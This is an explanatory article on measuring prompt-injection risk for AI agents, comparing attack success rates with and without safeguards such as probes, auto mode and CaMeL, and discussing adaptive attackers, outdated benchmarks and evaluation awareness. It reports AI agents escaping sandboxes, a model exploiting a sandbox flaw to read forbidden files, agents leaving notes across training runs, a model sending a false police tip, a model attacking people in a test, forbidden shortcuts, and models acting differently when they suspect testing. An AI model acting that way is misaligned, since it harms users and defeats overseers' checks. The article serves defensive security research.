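Published failure rates don't always cover the same kind of attack. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks. Its failure rate for indirect attacks, which matter more for an email assistant, was about 75 times as high.

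Comparisons over time are also difficult because testers replace attacks that have become too easy for models to resist. The Decoder reported in its article on Opus 5 that attackers succeeded against Fable 5 within 15 attempts in 2.8% of cases on the Gray Swan benchmark. By September the figure was 6.5%, on a larger set of attacks. OpenAI has retired two of its older prompt injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores, so there is no continuous series of results from those models to Astra.

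An attack success rate also doesn't measure the harm an agent causes when no one is attacking it. OpenAI tests for this separately by giving models ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions in simulated workplaces. Without instructions on when to ask for approval, Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 3.4% of these tests, down from 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI deliberately made these tests difficult, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

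## How much risk do safeguards remove?

Many of the rates given so far describe models with some or all of their safeguards switched off. Testers measure a safeguard's effect by running the same attacks with and without it and comparing the attack success rates. They should also run ordinary tasks both ways to measure how much the safeguard reduces utility. In published tests, safeguards stop anywhere from none to nearly all of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and those with the firmest guarantees tend to reduce utility the most.

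### The same attacks, with and without a safeguard

Anthropic's September 2026 system card includes several comparisons of this kind. One tests probes, which inspect tool output and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. The attacker, a stronger version of Gray Swan's automated attacker Shade, had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. All the models below used extended thinking.

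| Model | Successful attempts, without and with probes | Share of successes left | Scenarios broken at least once, without and with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87%, 12.80% | 23% | 38, 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87%, 34.09% | 39% | 40, 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93%, 18.21% | 20% | 40, 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47%, 15.76% | 81% | 36, 35 |

For Fable 5.1, probes reduced the number of successful attempts by more than three quarters but fully protected only two more scenarios. At those average rates, an attacker would need about eight attempts per success instead of about two. This makes a single malicious email much less likely to succeed but offers almost no protection against an attacker who can make 200 attempts unnoticed. Gray Swan had trained the attacker used in this test on the same 40 scenarios, so Anthropic treats the result as a stress test rather than a forecast.

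Older figures show a similar gap. VentureBeat reports that the desktop attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

Comparing results with and without a safeguard shows how much it helps only if the attacks work when it is off. On Fable 5.1's desktop test, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded without probes and two succeeded with them, so the probes had almost no successful attacks to prevent. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, had the same problem when it tested auto mode, Anthropic's automated check on what an agent reads and does. Anthropic reports that none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded with no safeguards, which is about two attempts in 2,160 if each model faced the full set. The test is therefore good evidence that the whole system resists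 those attacks, but very weak evidence of how much auto mode contributes.

### Fixed limits and detectors

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes deterministic controls from probabilistic ones. A deterministic control is a fixed limit that ordinary software enforces, such as a sandbox, a restriction on which files an agent can open, or a list of addresses it can contact. Probabilistic controls include training a model to resist planted instructions and running classifiers to detect them. These controls work most of the time, but their success rate depends on the attack.

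The wording of an email can't change a fixed limit, but fixed limits fail for other reasons. OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox through a flaw in the service that supplied software packages, and Anthropic's agents reached real companies because of a misunderstanding about whether the internet connection was closed.

The two kinds of control also tend to reduce different parts of the risk. A classifier makes an attack less likely to succeed, while a restriction on files limits the damage from an attack that succeeds. An attack success rate may not reflect that reduction in damage. If a tester counts any leaked file as a success, an agent that can open ten files gets the same score as one that can open ten thousand.

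Simon Willison argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that a detector that catches 99% of attacks is not good enough for security, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. He is right about attackers who can keep looking, but such a detector still prevents nearly all of the harm from strangers who each send one email and move on.

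### The Rule of Two

A fixed limit can apply to a combination of powers instead of a single one. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the lethal trifecta into a design rule, which Meta intends to last until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Within a session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
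- It can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, the agent should run only under supervision, such as human approval. Meta's last property is broader than Willison's, which covers only sending data out, so Meta's rule also applies to an assistant that can delete a user's messages but can't send any.

Meta gives examples of how to stay within the rule. A travel assistant that reads the web and knows the user's private details asks before it books anything. A research agent that browses freely and fills in forms does so in a browser with none of the user's logins. An agent can also change its combination partway through a session. For example, it can research a question online, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. The switch has to be one-way because a planted instruction from the web may still be in the agent's context.

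Memory can carry untrustworthy input from one session into another. If an agent saves a poisoned note on Monday and loads it on Tuesday, Tuesday's session includes untrustworthy input even if the agent reads nothing new. A developer who forgets to count memory as an input could think an agent satisfies the rule when it doesn't.

The rule also relies on human supervision in the cases where an attack could do the most damage, and people often approve dangerous actions without noticing the danger. Meta acknowledges this, and says that the rule does not address agents' own mistakes. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, didn't need private data or a hostile web page to send a false tip to the police. Meta offers no test results for the rule, so the case for it rests on reasoning about how attacks work.

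### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, doesn't try to recognise planted instructions. It keeps them away from the model that decides what to do. Willison explains it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and writes a short program: fetch the last email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder to that address.
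2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program, fetches the email. The privileged model never sees what is in it.
3. The interpreter gives the email to a second, "quarantined" model that has no tools. This model finds the address and must return it in the format of an email address.
4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email, which makes the address untrusted too.
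5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a security policy. If the user already trusts the address, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the interpreter can ask the user.

The split between the two models comes from a design Willison proposed in 2023. The split stops a planted instruction from adding an action to the program, but not from changing the information the program uses. An instruction in the email could still make the quarantined model return a stranger's address instead of Bob's, and the reminder would go to the stranger. The last two steps are meant to catch this.

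CaMeL is short for "capabilities for machine learning". Its capabilities are labels on pieces of data that record where each piece came from and who may read it, whereas the capabilities in Hardy's essay were references that carried permission to use a file.

When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL without its policy checks, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one of the models. With the checks on, every attack failed, but the agent became far less useful.

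Some requests are also unsafe under any such design. If a user tells an agent to open a file and follow whatever instructions it contains, the file's author controls what the agent does, at the user's request. The CaMeL paper treats a case of this kind as outside its threat model.

### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL stops nearly every attack in published tests, but estimates of how many ordinary tasks it keeps agents from completing vary widely. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) compare several defences for GPT-4o on AgentDojo in *Indirect Prompt Injections*. Without a defence, the agent completed 83.0% of ordinary tasks, and 57.7% of attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, it completed 53.6%, and no attacks succeeded. The comparison is loose because they couldn't fully reproduce CaMeL's results and used its designers' published figures instead.

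When the tasks contained attacks, the agent completed more of them with CaMeL (54.5%) than without it (50.0%), presumably because the attacks kept diverting the undefended agent from its work. But most emails aren't attacks, so the figures for tasks without attacks are closer to what a user would experience.

More recent models can perform better under CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on professional tasks that a lead agent divides among specialised agents. With CaMeL on every agent, GPT-5.5's completion rate fell only from 87.5% to 82.1%, but Claude Fable 5's fell from 88.4% to 67.0%, so even a strong model can lose a lot. The average loss across the five was 21.6 percentage points. The tests used no security policies, so the whole loss came from having to plan without seeing the data.

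On a version of AgentDojo adapted for groups of agents, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate per attempt from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the reduction came from two older models, GPT-4.1 (36.1% to 0.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6% to 0.4%). Fable 5's rate fell from 1.5% to zero, and GPT-5.5's was already zero. The benchmark therefore shows little benefit from CaMeL for the newest models, but it used a fixed set of attacks, and better ones might well get past GPT-5.5. CaMeL could still help against those, because its protection doesn't depend on a model noticing that something is an attack.

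The few attacks that still succeeded all happened where one agent handed work to another. CaMeL protects each agent from the text its own tools return, but if an agent puts some of that text into a request to a second agent, the second agent treats it as an instruction from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues stopped this by making agents pass data separately from instructions. No attack succeeded after that change, but the agents lost a further 3.2 points on average on the professional tasks.

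Two other reruns make CaMeL look much worse. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *MetaPermit* (2026), which used a single model, MiniMax-M2.7, found 5,581 runs in which both the attack and the user's task failed. In 4,706 of them, the agent made at most two tool calls. An agent that gives up that early is secure largely because it does so little. These failures occurred partly because the model often didn't write a program CaMeL could run, which a better model might fix. Both papers also present rival systems, so their researchers had less reason to make CaMeL perform well.

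CaMeL can also use many more tokens than an undefended agent. In tests of small models, *CapLite* (2026) reports that CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks but used 93,700 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent. CapLite let none through, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL, and used 17,100 tokens per task. Much of CaMeL's token use therefore seems to come from its particular design rather than from fixed limits in general.

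Desktop agents are a harder case because they normally look at the screen before every click, and CaMeL doesn't let the planning model see it. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program with a branch for each thing the screen might show. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with about five on AgentDojo. Of the tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without CaMeL, the protected agent completed 28% on its first attempt and 57% when the best of five attempts counted. Attackers could no longer add their own actions, but they could still mislead the model that reads the screen and so steer the agent down the wrong branch of its plan.

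### Probes and auto mode

Auto mode instead lets the agent plan as it goes. Anthropic describes two layers of protection, the first of which is a probe that scans each tool result and adds a warning if it looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. Then a language model that acts as a classifier reviews the riskier actions before they run. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. Instructions planted in a tool result therefore can't reach it directly, and the agent's explanations can't influence its decision.

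The classifier works in two stages. A quick check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower one reconsiders whatever the quick check flagged. Among real actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, while the full process blocked 0.4%. But the slower check also raised the miss rate, from 6.6% to 17%, on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the full process could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it.

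Later tests were more favourable. In the study where human testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands, auto mode blocked 89%. Separately, working with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, Anthropic strengthened the classifier against synthetic attacks, reducing its miss rate on them from 12% to 7%. These tests used different actions, so their results don't show a trend.

Auto mode's best result comes from browsers. Anthropic's September card reports a test of 110 browser scenarios with ten attempts at each. Without safeguards, 29 attempts (2.64%) succeeded against Fable 5.1, in ten different scenarios. With auto mode on, none did. This is a large improvement, though there are three reasons not to read it as a risk of zero:

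- No failures in 110 scenarios is still consistent with failures in about 3% of similar ones.
- The attacks came from testing against Claude Opus 4.7. Somebody who could practise against auto mode itself might do better.
- The product in the test, Claude Cowork, always runs probes. Anthropic turned them off only for the comparison, so a customer who switches on auto mode gains less than the figures suggest.

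Safeguards appear to reduce useful work only slightly. With a false alarm rate of 0.4%, they would block about four of every 1,000 harmless actions, and the agent can usually try another route. However, that estimate comes from coding by Anthropic's own staff, and the browser results don't include how many of the users' tasks the agent completed.

### When one safeguard weakens another

When Fable 5.1's cyber classifier blocks a request, the system falls back to the older Claude Opus 4.8. This lets users continue legitimate work, but it can also switch an agent to a different model in the middle of a task.

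In the coding test with the stronger attacker, a safeguard against misuse sent about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to Opus 4.8, which was much easier to mislead. Anthropic found that every successful attack came through Opus 4.8's responses, and that none of the 2,826 requests Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijack. Attacks must therefore have worked on roughly nine in ten of the requests that Opus 4.8 handled.

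The browser test also suggests that fallback responses are more vulnerable. They made up about 16% of attempts on Fable 5.1 but 21 of the 29 successful attacks. About 12% of fallback attempts succeeded, compared with just under 1% of the rest, though here too the requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly may have been the easier ones. The only attack that succeeded against auto mode in that test was on the earlier Fable 5, and it also came after a fallback to Opus 4.8.

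Fallback made almost no difference on the Gray Swan benchmark, so the problem doesn't appear everywhere. But a developer that tested the new model and the cyber classifier separately would have missed it. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. Refusing the blocked requests outright would close this gap, but it would also stop many harmless coding tasks partway through.

### Do layers multiply protection?

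Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat auto mode's two layers independently. If that were strictly true, two layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 1%.

The general formula is:

chance of passing both = chance of passing layer 1 × chance of passing layer 2, given that the attack passed layer 1

Multiplying the two overall miss rates is correct only if attacks that get past the first layer are as likely as any others to get past the second. If both layers miss the same 10% of attacks, the combined miss rate is still 10%, and the second layer stops no additional attacks.

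Even a mild overlap in the attacks that two layers miss raises the combined miss rate. Suppose both layers miss 2% of attacks in half of all scenarios and 18% in the other half, so each misses 10% on average. If their failures are independent within each scenario, the combined rate is (0.02² + 0.18²) ÷ 2, or about 1.6%, instead of the 1% expected if their failures were independent overall. Successful attacks do cluster in certain scenarios, so some overlap of this kind is likely.

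Hiding tool results from the classifier is a sensible way to reduce the overlap, because text in them that fools the agent can't also fool the classifier. Anthropic still accepts that an attack that hijacks the agent might also get past the classifier.

The probes look less independent. They work by adding a warning, so they help only if the model under attack responds to it. That may be why 81% of the successful attacks on Sonnet 5 in the coding test still worked with probes, and 93% when the model ran without extended thinking, but only 20% of those on Opus 5. The attacks that worked on Sonnet 5 may also have been the hardest for probes to detect. Either way, one can't multiply the probes' effect on one model by the attack success rate of another.

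Using a second model as a checker doesn't stop every attack. Foerster and colleagues tried this for their desktop agent, using models from two other companies to check what the screen-reading model reported. An altered image still got through because it led the screen-reading model to give a plausible answer, which the checkers accepted. Making the checkers stricter led to more false alarms on harmless tasks.

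Layers can also fail together when people decide to turn some of them off. When OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into real systems, the developers had turned off the usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Containment was the main protection left, and it failed.

Testers could measure the overlap by running the same attacks four ways: with no safeguards, with probes only, with the action classifier only, and with both. If probes left 20% of the successful attacks and the classifier left 10%, both together should leave about 2% if they miss attacks independently. A result of 8% would mean that the probes also miss most of the attacks the classifier misses. Anthropic's September card covers probes alone in coding and on desktops, and both layers together in browsers, so its results don't show how much the layers overlap.

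### Are fixed limits worth the lost usefulness?

The argument for fixed limits is that they hold against attacks nobody has thought of yet. Developers can inspect them without guessing how a model will react to new wording, and many also limit the damage from an agent's own mistakes. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by 11 researchers from organisations including IBM, ETH Zurich, Google and Microsoft, who recommend deliberately building agents that can't solve arbitrary tasks. On this view, an attacker could use an unrestricted agent for anything its user could.

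The objection to fixed limits is that people want agents because they can handle tasks nobody planned for. A program written in advance can send Bob a reminder, but it can't easily "deal with whatever came in overnight". Fixed limits also take effort to maintain. Anthropic points out that a sandbox needs configuring for each new capability, and CaMeL's users have to write and update security policies. If the limits are too tight, the agent constantly asks for permission, and users may approve without reading or turn the protection off. A limit that stops every attack in a test might then stop far fewer in practice.

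How convincing this is depends on the task. For work with predictable steps, GPT-5.5's loss of about five percentage points seems reasonable in exchange for keeping strangers' text out of the planning. The Fable 5 and desktop results show much larger losses, and I wouldn't expect many users to accept them for everyday work.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests combining the two kinds of control, which doesn't require anything as strict as CaMeL. A company could let its email assistant read everything and plan freely, use probes and a classifier to catch most attacks, and have the harness block messages to anyone outside an approved list. An attack that got past the detectors still couldn't make the assistant email the contract to a stranger, though it could make it leave an urgent message out of the morning summary.

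## Why does a single round of testing understate the risk that remains?

One round of testing measures how well one version of an agent resists the attacks testers have at the time. Attackers keep improving and developers keep changing the agent, so the result can be out of date within weeks. For Claude Opus 5, a stronger attacker raised the share of attack attempts that succeeded in one coding test from 2.68% to 90.93%. Tests can also make an agent look less secure than it is in daily use, because testers often give their attackers advantages that a stranger sending one email doesn't have.

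### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker changes its attacks according to how the target responds. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations used such attackers against 12 published safeguards. The designers of most of these safeguards had reported attack success rates close to zero, usually after testing them with stored attacks or with automated attacks not tailored to the safeguard.

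For each safeguard, the researchers picked the attack they thought most likely to beat it. Their automated attackers repeatedly generated a batch of attack texts, scored each one, and used the best to produce the next batch. More than 500 people also took part in an online attack contest.

The table covers eight of the ten safeguards against prompt injection. The rates are measured at the end of a search, so they are closer to a rate per scenario than a rate per attempt.

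| Safeguard | How it works | Success rate of the adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside content | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Use a separate model to detect attacks | Above 90% for each |
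| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to detect attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's real request, to see whether it makes the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew how MELON worked |

AgentDojo's stored attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. The attackers also beat StruQ and Data Sentinel, the other two safeguards against prompt injection, in every case the researchers tried. The last two of the 12, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are instead meant to stop users from getting harmful content out of a model. Attacks succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers.

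Most of these safeguards failed because they relied on new attacks resembling old ones. Prompt Sandwiching, for instance, reminds the model of its user's task, which doesn't help when an attack presents the harmful action as part of that task. Many of the attacks that got past the detectors looked like ordinary office messages, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also have blocked many harmless ones.

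The researchers gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each safeguard could fail, not how much effort it would take. They didn't test fixed limits like CaMeL's, so the results don't show that every safeguard is useless. But they do show that a near-zero success rate for stored attacks is very weak evidence of how a safeguard will perform against an attacker who adapts. Even a large number of failed attacks can't prove that a safeguard is secure, because a single later success would prove that it can fail.

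In 2025, people were still better attackers than automated search. On selected scenarios and safeguards, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contest participants collectively succeeded every time. OpenAI's GPT-Red has since far outperformed people on a copy of the later public competition, so a company with a strong enough model can now adapt its attacks without recruiting hundreds of people.

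### The same model against a stronger attacker

Anthropic's September 2026 system card gives coding results for two versions of Shade, the automated attacker that Gray Swan trains against earlier Claude models. The stronger version had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Both had 200 attempts at each of the same 40 scenarios.

These are the results without probes, for models with extended thinking.

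| Model | Original attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% of attempts, 27 of 40 scenarios | 90.93% of attempts, all 40 scenarios |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70%, 31 scenarios | 86.87%, all 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26%, 31 scenarios | 56.87%, 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3%, 7 scenarios | 19.47%, 36 |

Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July and published both results on 1 September. The model had not weakened in that time, but a company that had relied on the original attacker's result would have underestimated the stronger attacker's success rate by a factor of 34.

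These figures include fallbacks to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which gave 57% of the valid responses when the original attacker tested Opus 5. Fallbacks probably don't explain most of the increase. Even if Opus 4.8 again gave 57% of the responses and the stronger attacker hijacked all of them, the attacker would still have had to succeed against about 79% of Opus 5's own responses to reach 90.93% overall. Anthropic confirms that some attacks succeeded against Opus 5 directly.

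Sonnet 5 gives a cleaner comparison because none of its requests fell back to another model in the original attacker's test. Its rate still rose about 65-fold, and without extended thinking it rose about 270-fold, from 0.15% to 40.30%.

The stronger attacker also reversed a ranking. Opus 5 had looked more than three times as resistant as Fable 5.1, but the stronger attacker succeeded against it far more often. A company choosing between the two on the first result would have picked the one that did worse in the second. (Most of Fable 5.1's responses came from Opus 4.8 in both tests, so this compares the two systems that customers get, not the two models.)

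Gray Swan trained both attackers on the same 40 scenarios that it used for the test. Neither rate therefore estimates how often an attacker would succeed in a company's own code, which the attacker has probably never seen. Both attackers had this advantage, so it can't explain the difference between their rates. But the stronger attacker may also have practised on the model it was attacking, because by September the "earlier" Claude models it trained against could have included Opus 5.

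### Benchmarks that go out of date

A static benchmark becomes outdated even if the model stays the same. In July, Anthropic reported that attackers on the Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts against Opus 5. In September, the figure was 4.8%.

Between the runs, Gray Swan's competitions produced new attacks, so the benchmark grew from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The September test also ran with the usual classifiers for dangerous requests switched on, so it included fallbacks, unlike the July test.

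The new attacks are a more likely cause of the increase than the fallback responses. Fable 5's attack success rate also rose, from 2.8% to 6.5%, even though attacks on its fallback responses succeeded slightly less often (1.13%) than attacks on its own responses (1.43%). The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which never falls back to a Claude model, rose from 20.0% in Anthropic's July comparison to 27.0% on the nearly identical set of 1,810 attacks that OpenAI reported.

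If Opus 5 did exactly as well as before on the 28 old scenarios, its average rate on the nine new ones would be:

(37 × 4.8% − 28 × 2.0%) ÷ 9 ≈ 13.5%

That is nearly seven times its rate on the old ones. The true difference may be smaller, since some of the new attacks may belong to old scenarios. The newer attacks may be better, or developers may have trained their models on the older ones. Either way, the July figure understated Opus 5's vulnerability to the attacks people were using by September.

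Benchmarks can also become too easy to be informative. Anthropic has stopped reporting Agent Red Teaming, an older Gray Swan benchmark, because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases.

An updated test doesn't always give a worse result. In Anthropic's browser test, the share of attack attempts that succeeded against Opus 5 without safeguards fell from 3.70% in July to 2.09% in September, after Anthropic replaced a set of 129 scenarios with one of 110.

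The Decoder's headline for the July browser results was that Opus 5 "may have solved" browser-based prompt injection. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios, and none succeeded in the 110 scenarios in September. The result held up in a second round but applied only to browsers. The same model's coding result, measured without probes or auto mode, was 90.93%.

### Testing one system and deploying another

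Developers often test the model in one configuration and sell it in another. In July, Anthropic reported that 0.56% of Shade's attempts against Opus 5 succeeded in the coding test, with successes in 13 of the 40 scenarios. In September, the original attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts, with successes in 27 scenarios. Its success rate against Sonnet 5, which had no fallbacks, was about 0.3% both times, so the attacker had probably not improved.

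The difference seems to come from including the fallbacks that customers experience. In July, attacks on Opus 4.8 had succeeded 7.03% of the time. A mixture of 57% Opus 4.8 and 43% Opus 5 would give:

0.57 × 7.03% + 0.43 × 0.56% ≈ 4.2%

The measured 2.68% is lower, perhaps because the requests that fell back weren't typical, but fallbacks are more than enough to explain the rise. The July figure described Opus 5 fairly well but was a poor guide to the system people were using.

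Gray Swan's mislabelled "without thinking" runs caused a similar problem. The testers had left the thinking setting blank, but thinking was on by default for the newest models.

On desktops, the mislabelled July result for Opus 5 was 0.39% of attempts, in one of 14 scenarios, while the corrected result was 3.57%, in four scenarios. The September test also added fallbacks, but these are unlikely to explain the ninefold rise, because the rate with thinking fell from 0.54% to 0.18% over the same period. A company that had turned thinking off to save time or money would have been relying on results for a different configuration. For Sonnet 5 on desktops without thinking, the corrected rate was lower, at 4.86% instead of 6.04%.

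If a company's harness also left the setting blank, the same change of default would have made its deployed agent reason differently once the company moved to the newer models, even though nobody had edited the harness. This change probably made some agents safer, but a change to another default might make them less safe.

Companies also give agents new tools and permissions after testing them. Even a harness that only remembers its user's past approvals can make attacks much more likely to succeed. With such a harness, attacks on GPT-4.1 went from never succeeding to succeeding in 27.9% of cases.

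### Long runs, groups of agents and rare behaviour

Testers can't cover every situation, and they tend to leave out those that take a lot of work to set up. Anthropic uses an automated audit to look for harmful behaviour in simulated situations. The company says the audit has relatively thin coverage of very long tasks and of several agents working together.

A tester who ran one agent on one short task would have missed two problems that have already occurred. In the weeks before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents left notes for one another across separate training runs. In groups of agents, the few attacks that got past the CaMeL defense succeeded where one agent handed work to another.

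Testers miss some failures even in situations they cover. While testing Fable 5.1 before its release, an outside partner caught the model using a flaw in its sandbox to read files it shouldn't have been able to reach. The partner then looked back and found that Fable 5 had used the same flaw. Fable 5 had been through its own round of testing, and nobody had reported the problem. Anthropic rates the incident as low severity, but acknowledges that outside evaluators, not its internal evaluations, caught it and the more serious incidents in its cyber tests.

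Rare behaviours are the hardest to find in testing. Before publishing the September card, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal discussions and asked it to review the draft. Mythos 5 pointed out that the draft's list of blind spots left out some known gaps, including thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of test runs to characterise well.

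Suppose an agent does something seriously harmful in one session out of a million. A developer that ran 50,000 realistic tests would have about a 5% chance of seeing it. If customers ran a million sessions a day, it would happen about once a day. Testers can improve their odds by concentrating on situations where they expect trouble, but this works only if they guess those situations correctly.

### Models that recognise tests

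A test may also mislead if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Researchers call this suspicion *evaluation awareness*, and it is common in the newest models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

Anthropic's own figure is lower because it counts only transcripts in which the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice it made. Investigators reviewed transcripts from the automated audit using tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meets that standard. Mythos 5.2 reached it in 43% of transcripts, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a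 LessWrong forum post. The figures for earlier models were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of what the awareness does to the model's behaviour, either how large the effect is or whether it makes the model act better or worse. The 43% figure therefore shows that test results may be distorted, but nobody can use it to correct them.

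There is some evidence that models behave better when they think they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), another LessWrong post, describes a test in an environment designed to tempt a model into cheating. Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt also mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same addition hardly affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a few days and the comparison covers a single environment, so peralice calls the findings very tentative.

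Some evidence suggests that a test could also make a model look worse than it would in ordinary use. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the AISI test in which Mythos 5 had attacked real people. The model often attacked after reasoning, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

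*Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* describes experiments on open-source reasoning models in which researchers found the internal activity linked to test awareness and turned it up or down. This changed the models' safety behaviour significantly, but the effect differed between models, so a correction for test awareness that worked for one model might be wrong for another.

Reading a model's reasoning isn't a reliable way to detect evaluation awareness. According to the LessWrong post *where we are on evaluation awareness*, researchers who examined a Mythos model's internal activity found it recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour without mentioning this in its reasoning. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes.

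A simple formula shows why the frequency of awareness matters. If a model recognises a share q of tests, misbehaves at rate a when it recognises them and at rate b when it doesn't, the measured rate is:

q × a + (1 − q) × b

Suppose, using invented rates, that a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it recognises a test and 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 43% of tests, the measured rate is about 6.1%. If it recognises 96%, the measured rate falls to about 1.4%, and the model looks much safer even though it still misbehaves 10% of the time in ordinary use. If a model instead misbehaves more often when it recognises a test, the measured rate overstates how often it misbehaves in ordinary use.

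None of these studies measured whether test awareness affects resistance to planted instructions, but it plausibly could. Nearly every scenario in a prompt injection test contains an attack, whereas very few real emails do, so a model that recognised the format might treat the content more cautiously than it would in real use.

### When tests overstate the risk

Anthropic describes its tests with Shade as deliberately permissive. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they attack, and repeated attempts make them more likely to be noticed. Anthropic's browser test also raises the measured rate by making sure that the model encounters every attack. Anthropic checked the successful browser attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

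How much the number of attempts matters depends on how often each one succeeds. Suppose an attacker keeps trying until an attack works or until someone notices a failed attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and defenders notice each failure with probability d, the attacker's chance of succeeding first is:

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d)

The table applies this to three measured rates, with invented chances of detection.

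| Success rate per attempt | Attacker's chance if defenders notice 1% of failures | Attacker's chance if defenders notice 10% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% (Fable 5.1 on desktops) | 6.5% | 0.7% |
| 2.68% (Opus 5 in coding, original attacker) | 73% | 22% |
| 90.93% (Opus 5 in coding, stronger attacker) | 99.9% | 99% |

The objection about 200 unnoticed attempts therefore applies well to the desktop result. Two of the 14 scenarios failed at least once, but few real attackers would get enough tries to find the weakness. The objection applies much less to the 90.93% result, because the first attempt would usually succeed.

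The better objection to that result is that the attacker had trained on the test scenarios. It is unclear how much this helped, because the published results don't include scenarios the attacker hadn't seen. The MELON experiment suggests that keeping attackers from knowing how a safeguard works protects the target only partially. An attacker without that knowledge still succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 95% for one that had it. But even the less informed attacker could see how the target responded and try again, which a stranger who sends one email and never hears back can't do.

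Tests are most likely to overstate the risk when a company builds an agent for its own use, gives it unusual tools, and has staff look into failed attacks. An outsider can't easily get a copy of such an agent to practise on. *The Attacker Moves Second* also concedes that detectors can block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, which may be most of what such a company faces.

A single round of testing is most likely to understate the remaining risk for a popular product that people use with its default settings. An attacker can subscribe to the product, practise on their own account, and send only the finished attack to other people. The victims never see the failed attempts, although the developer might.

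The remaining risk can also change over time. Few criminals may have a tool as good as the stronger version of Shade today, so its results probably exaggerate the current danger to most coding agents. Those results would become more realistic if similar tools became cheap while companies were still running Opus 5.

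## How can testing continue after release?

After release, developers can keep searching for new attacks, rerun old ones whenever the agent changes, and monitor what it does in real use. Each method leaves gaps that another can partly fill. Most published figures come from tests developers ran while preparing a new model, so outsiders know much less about what happens between releases.
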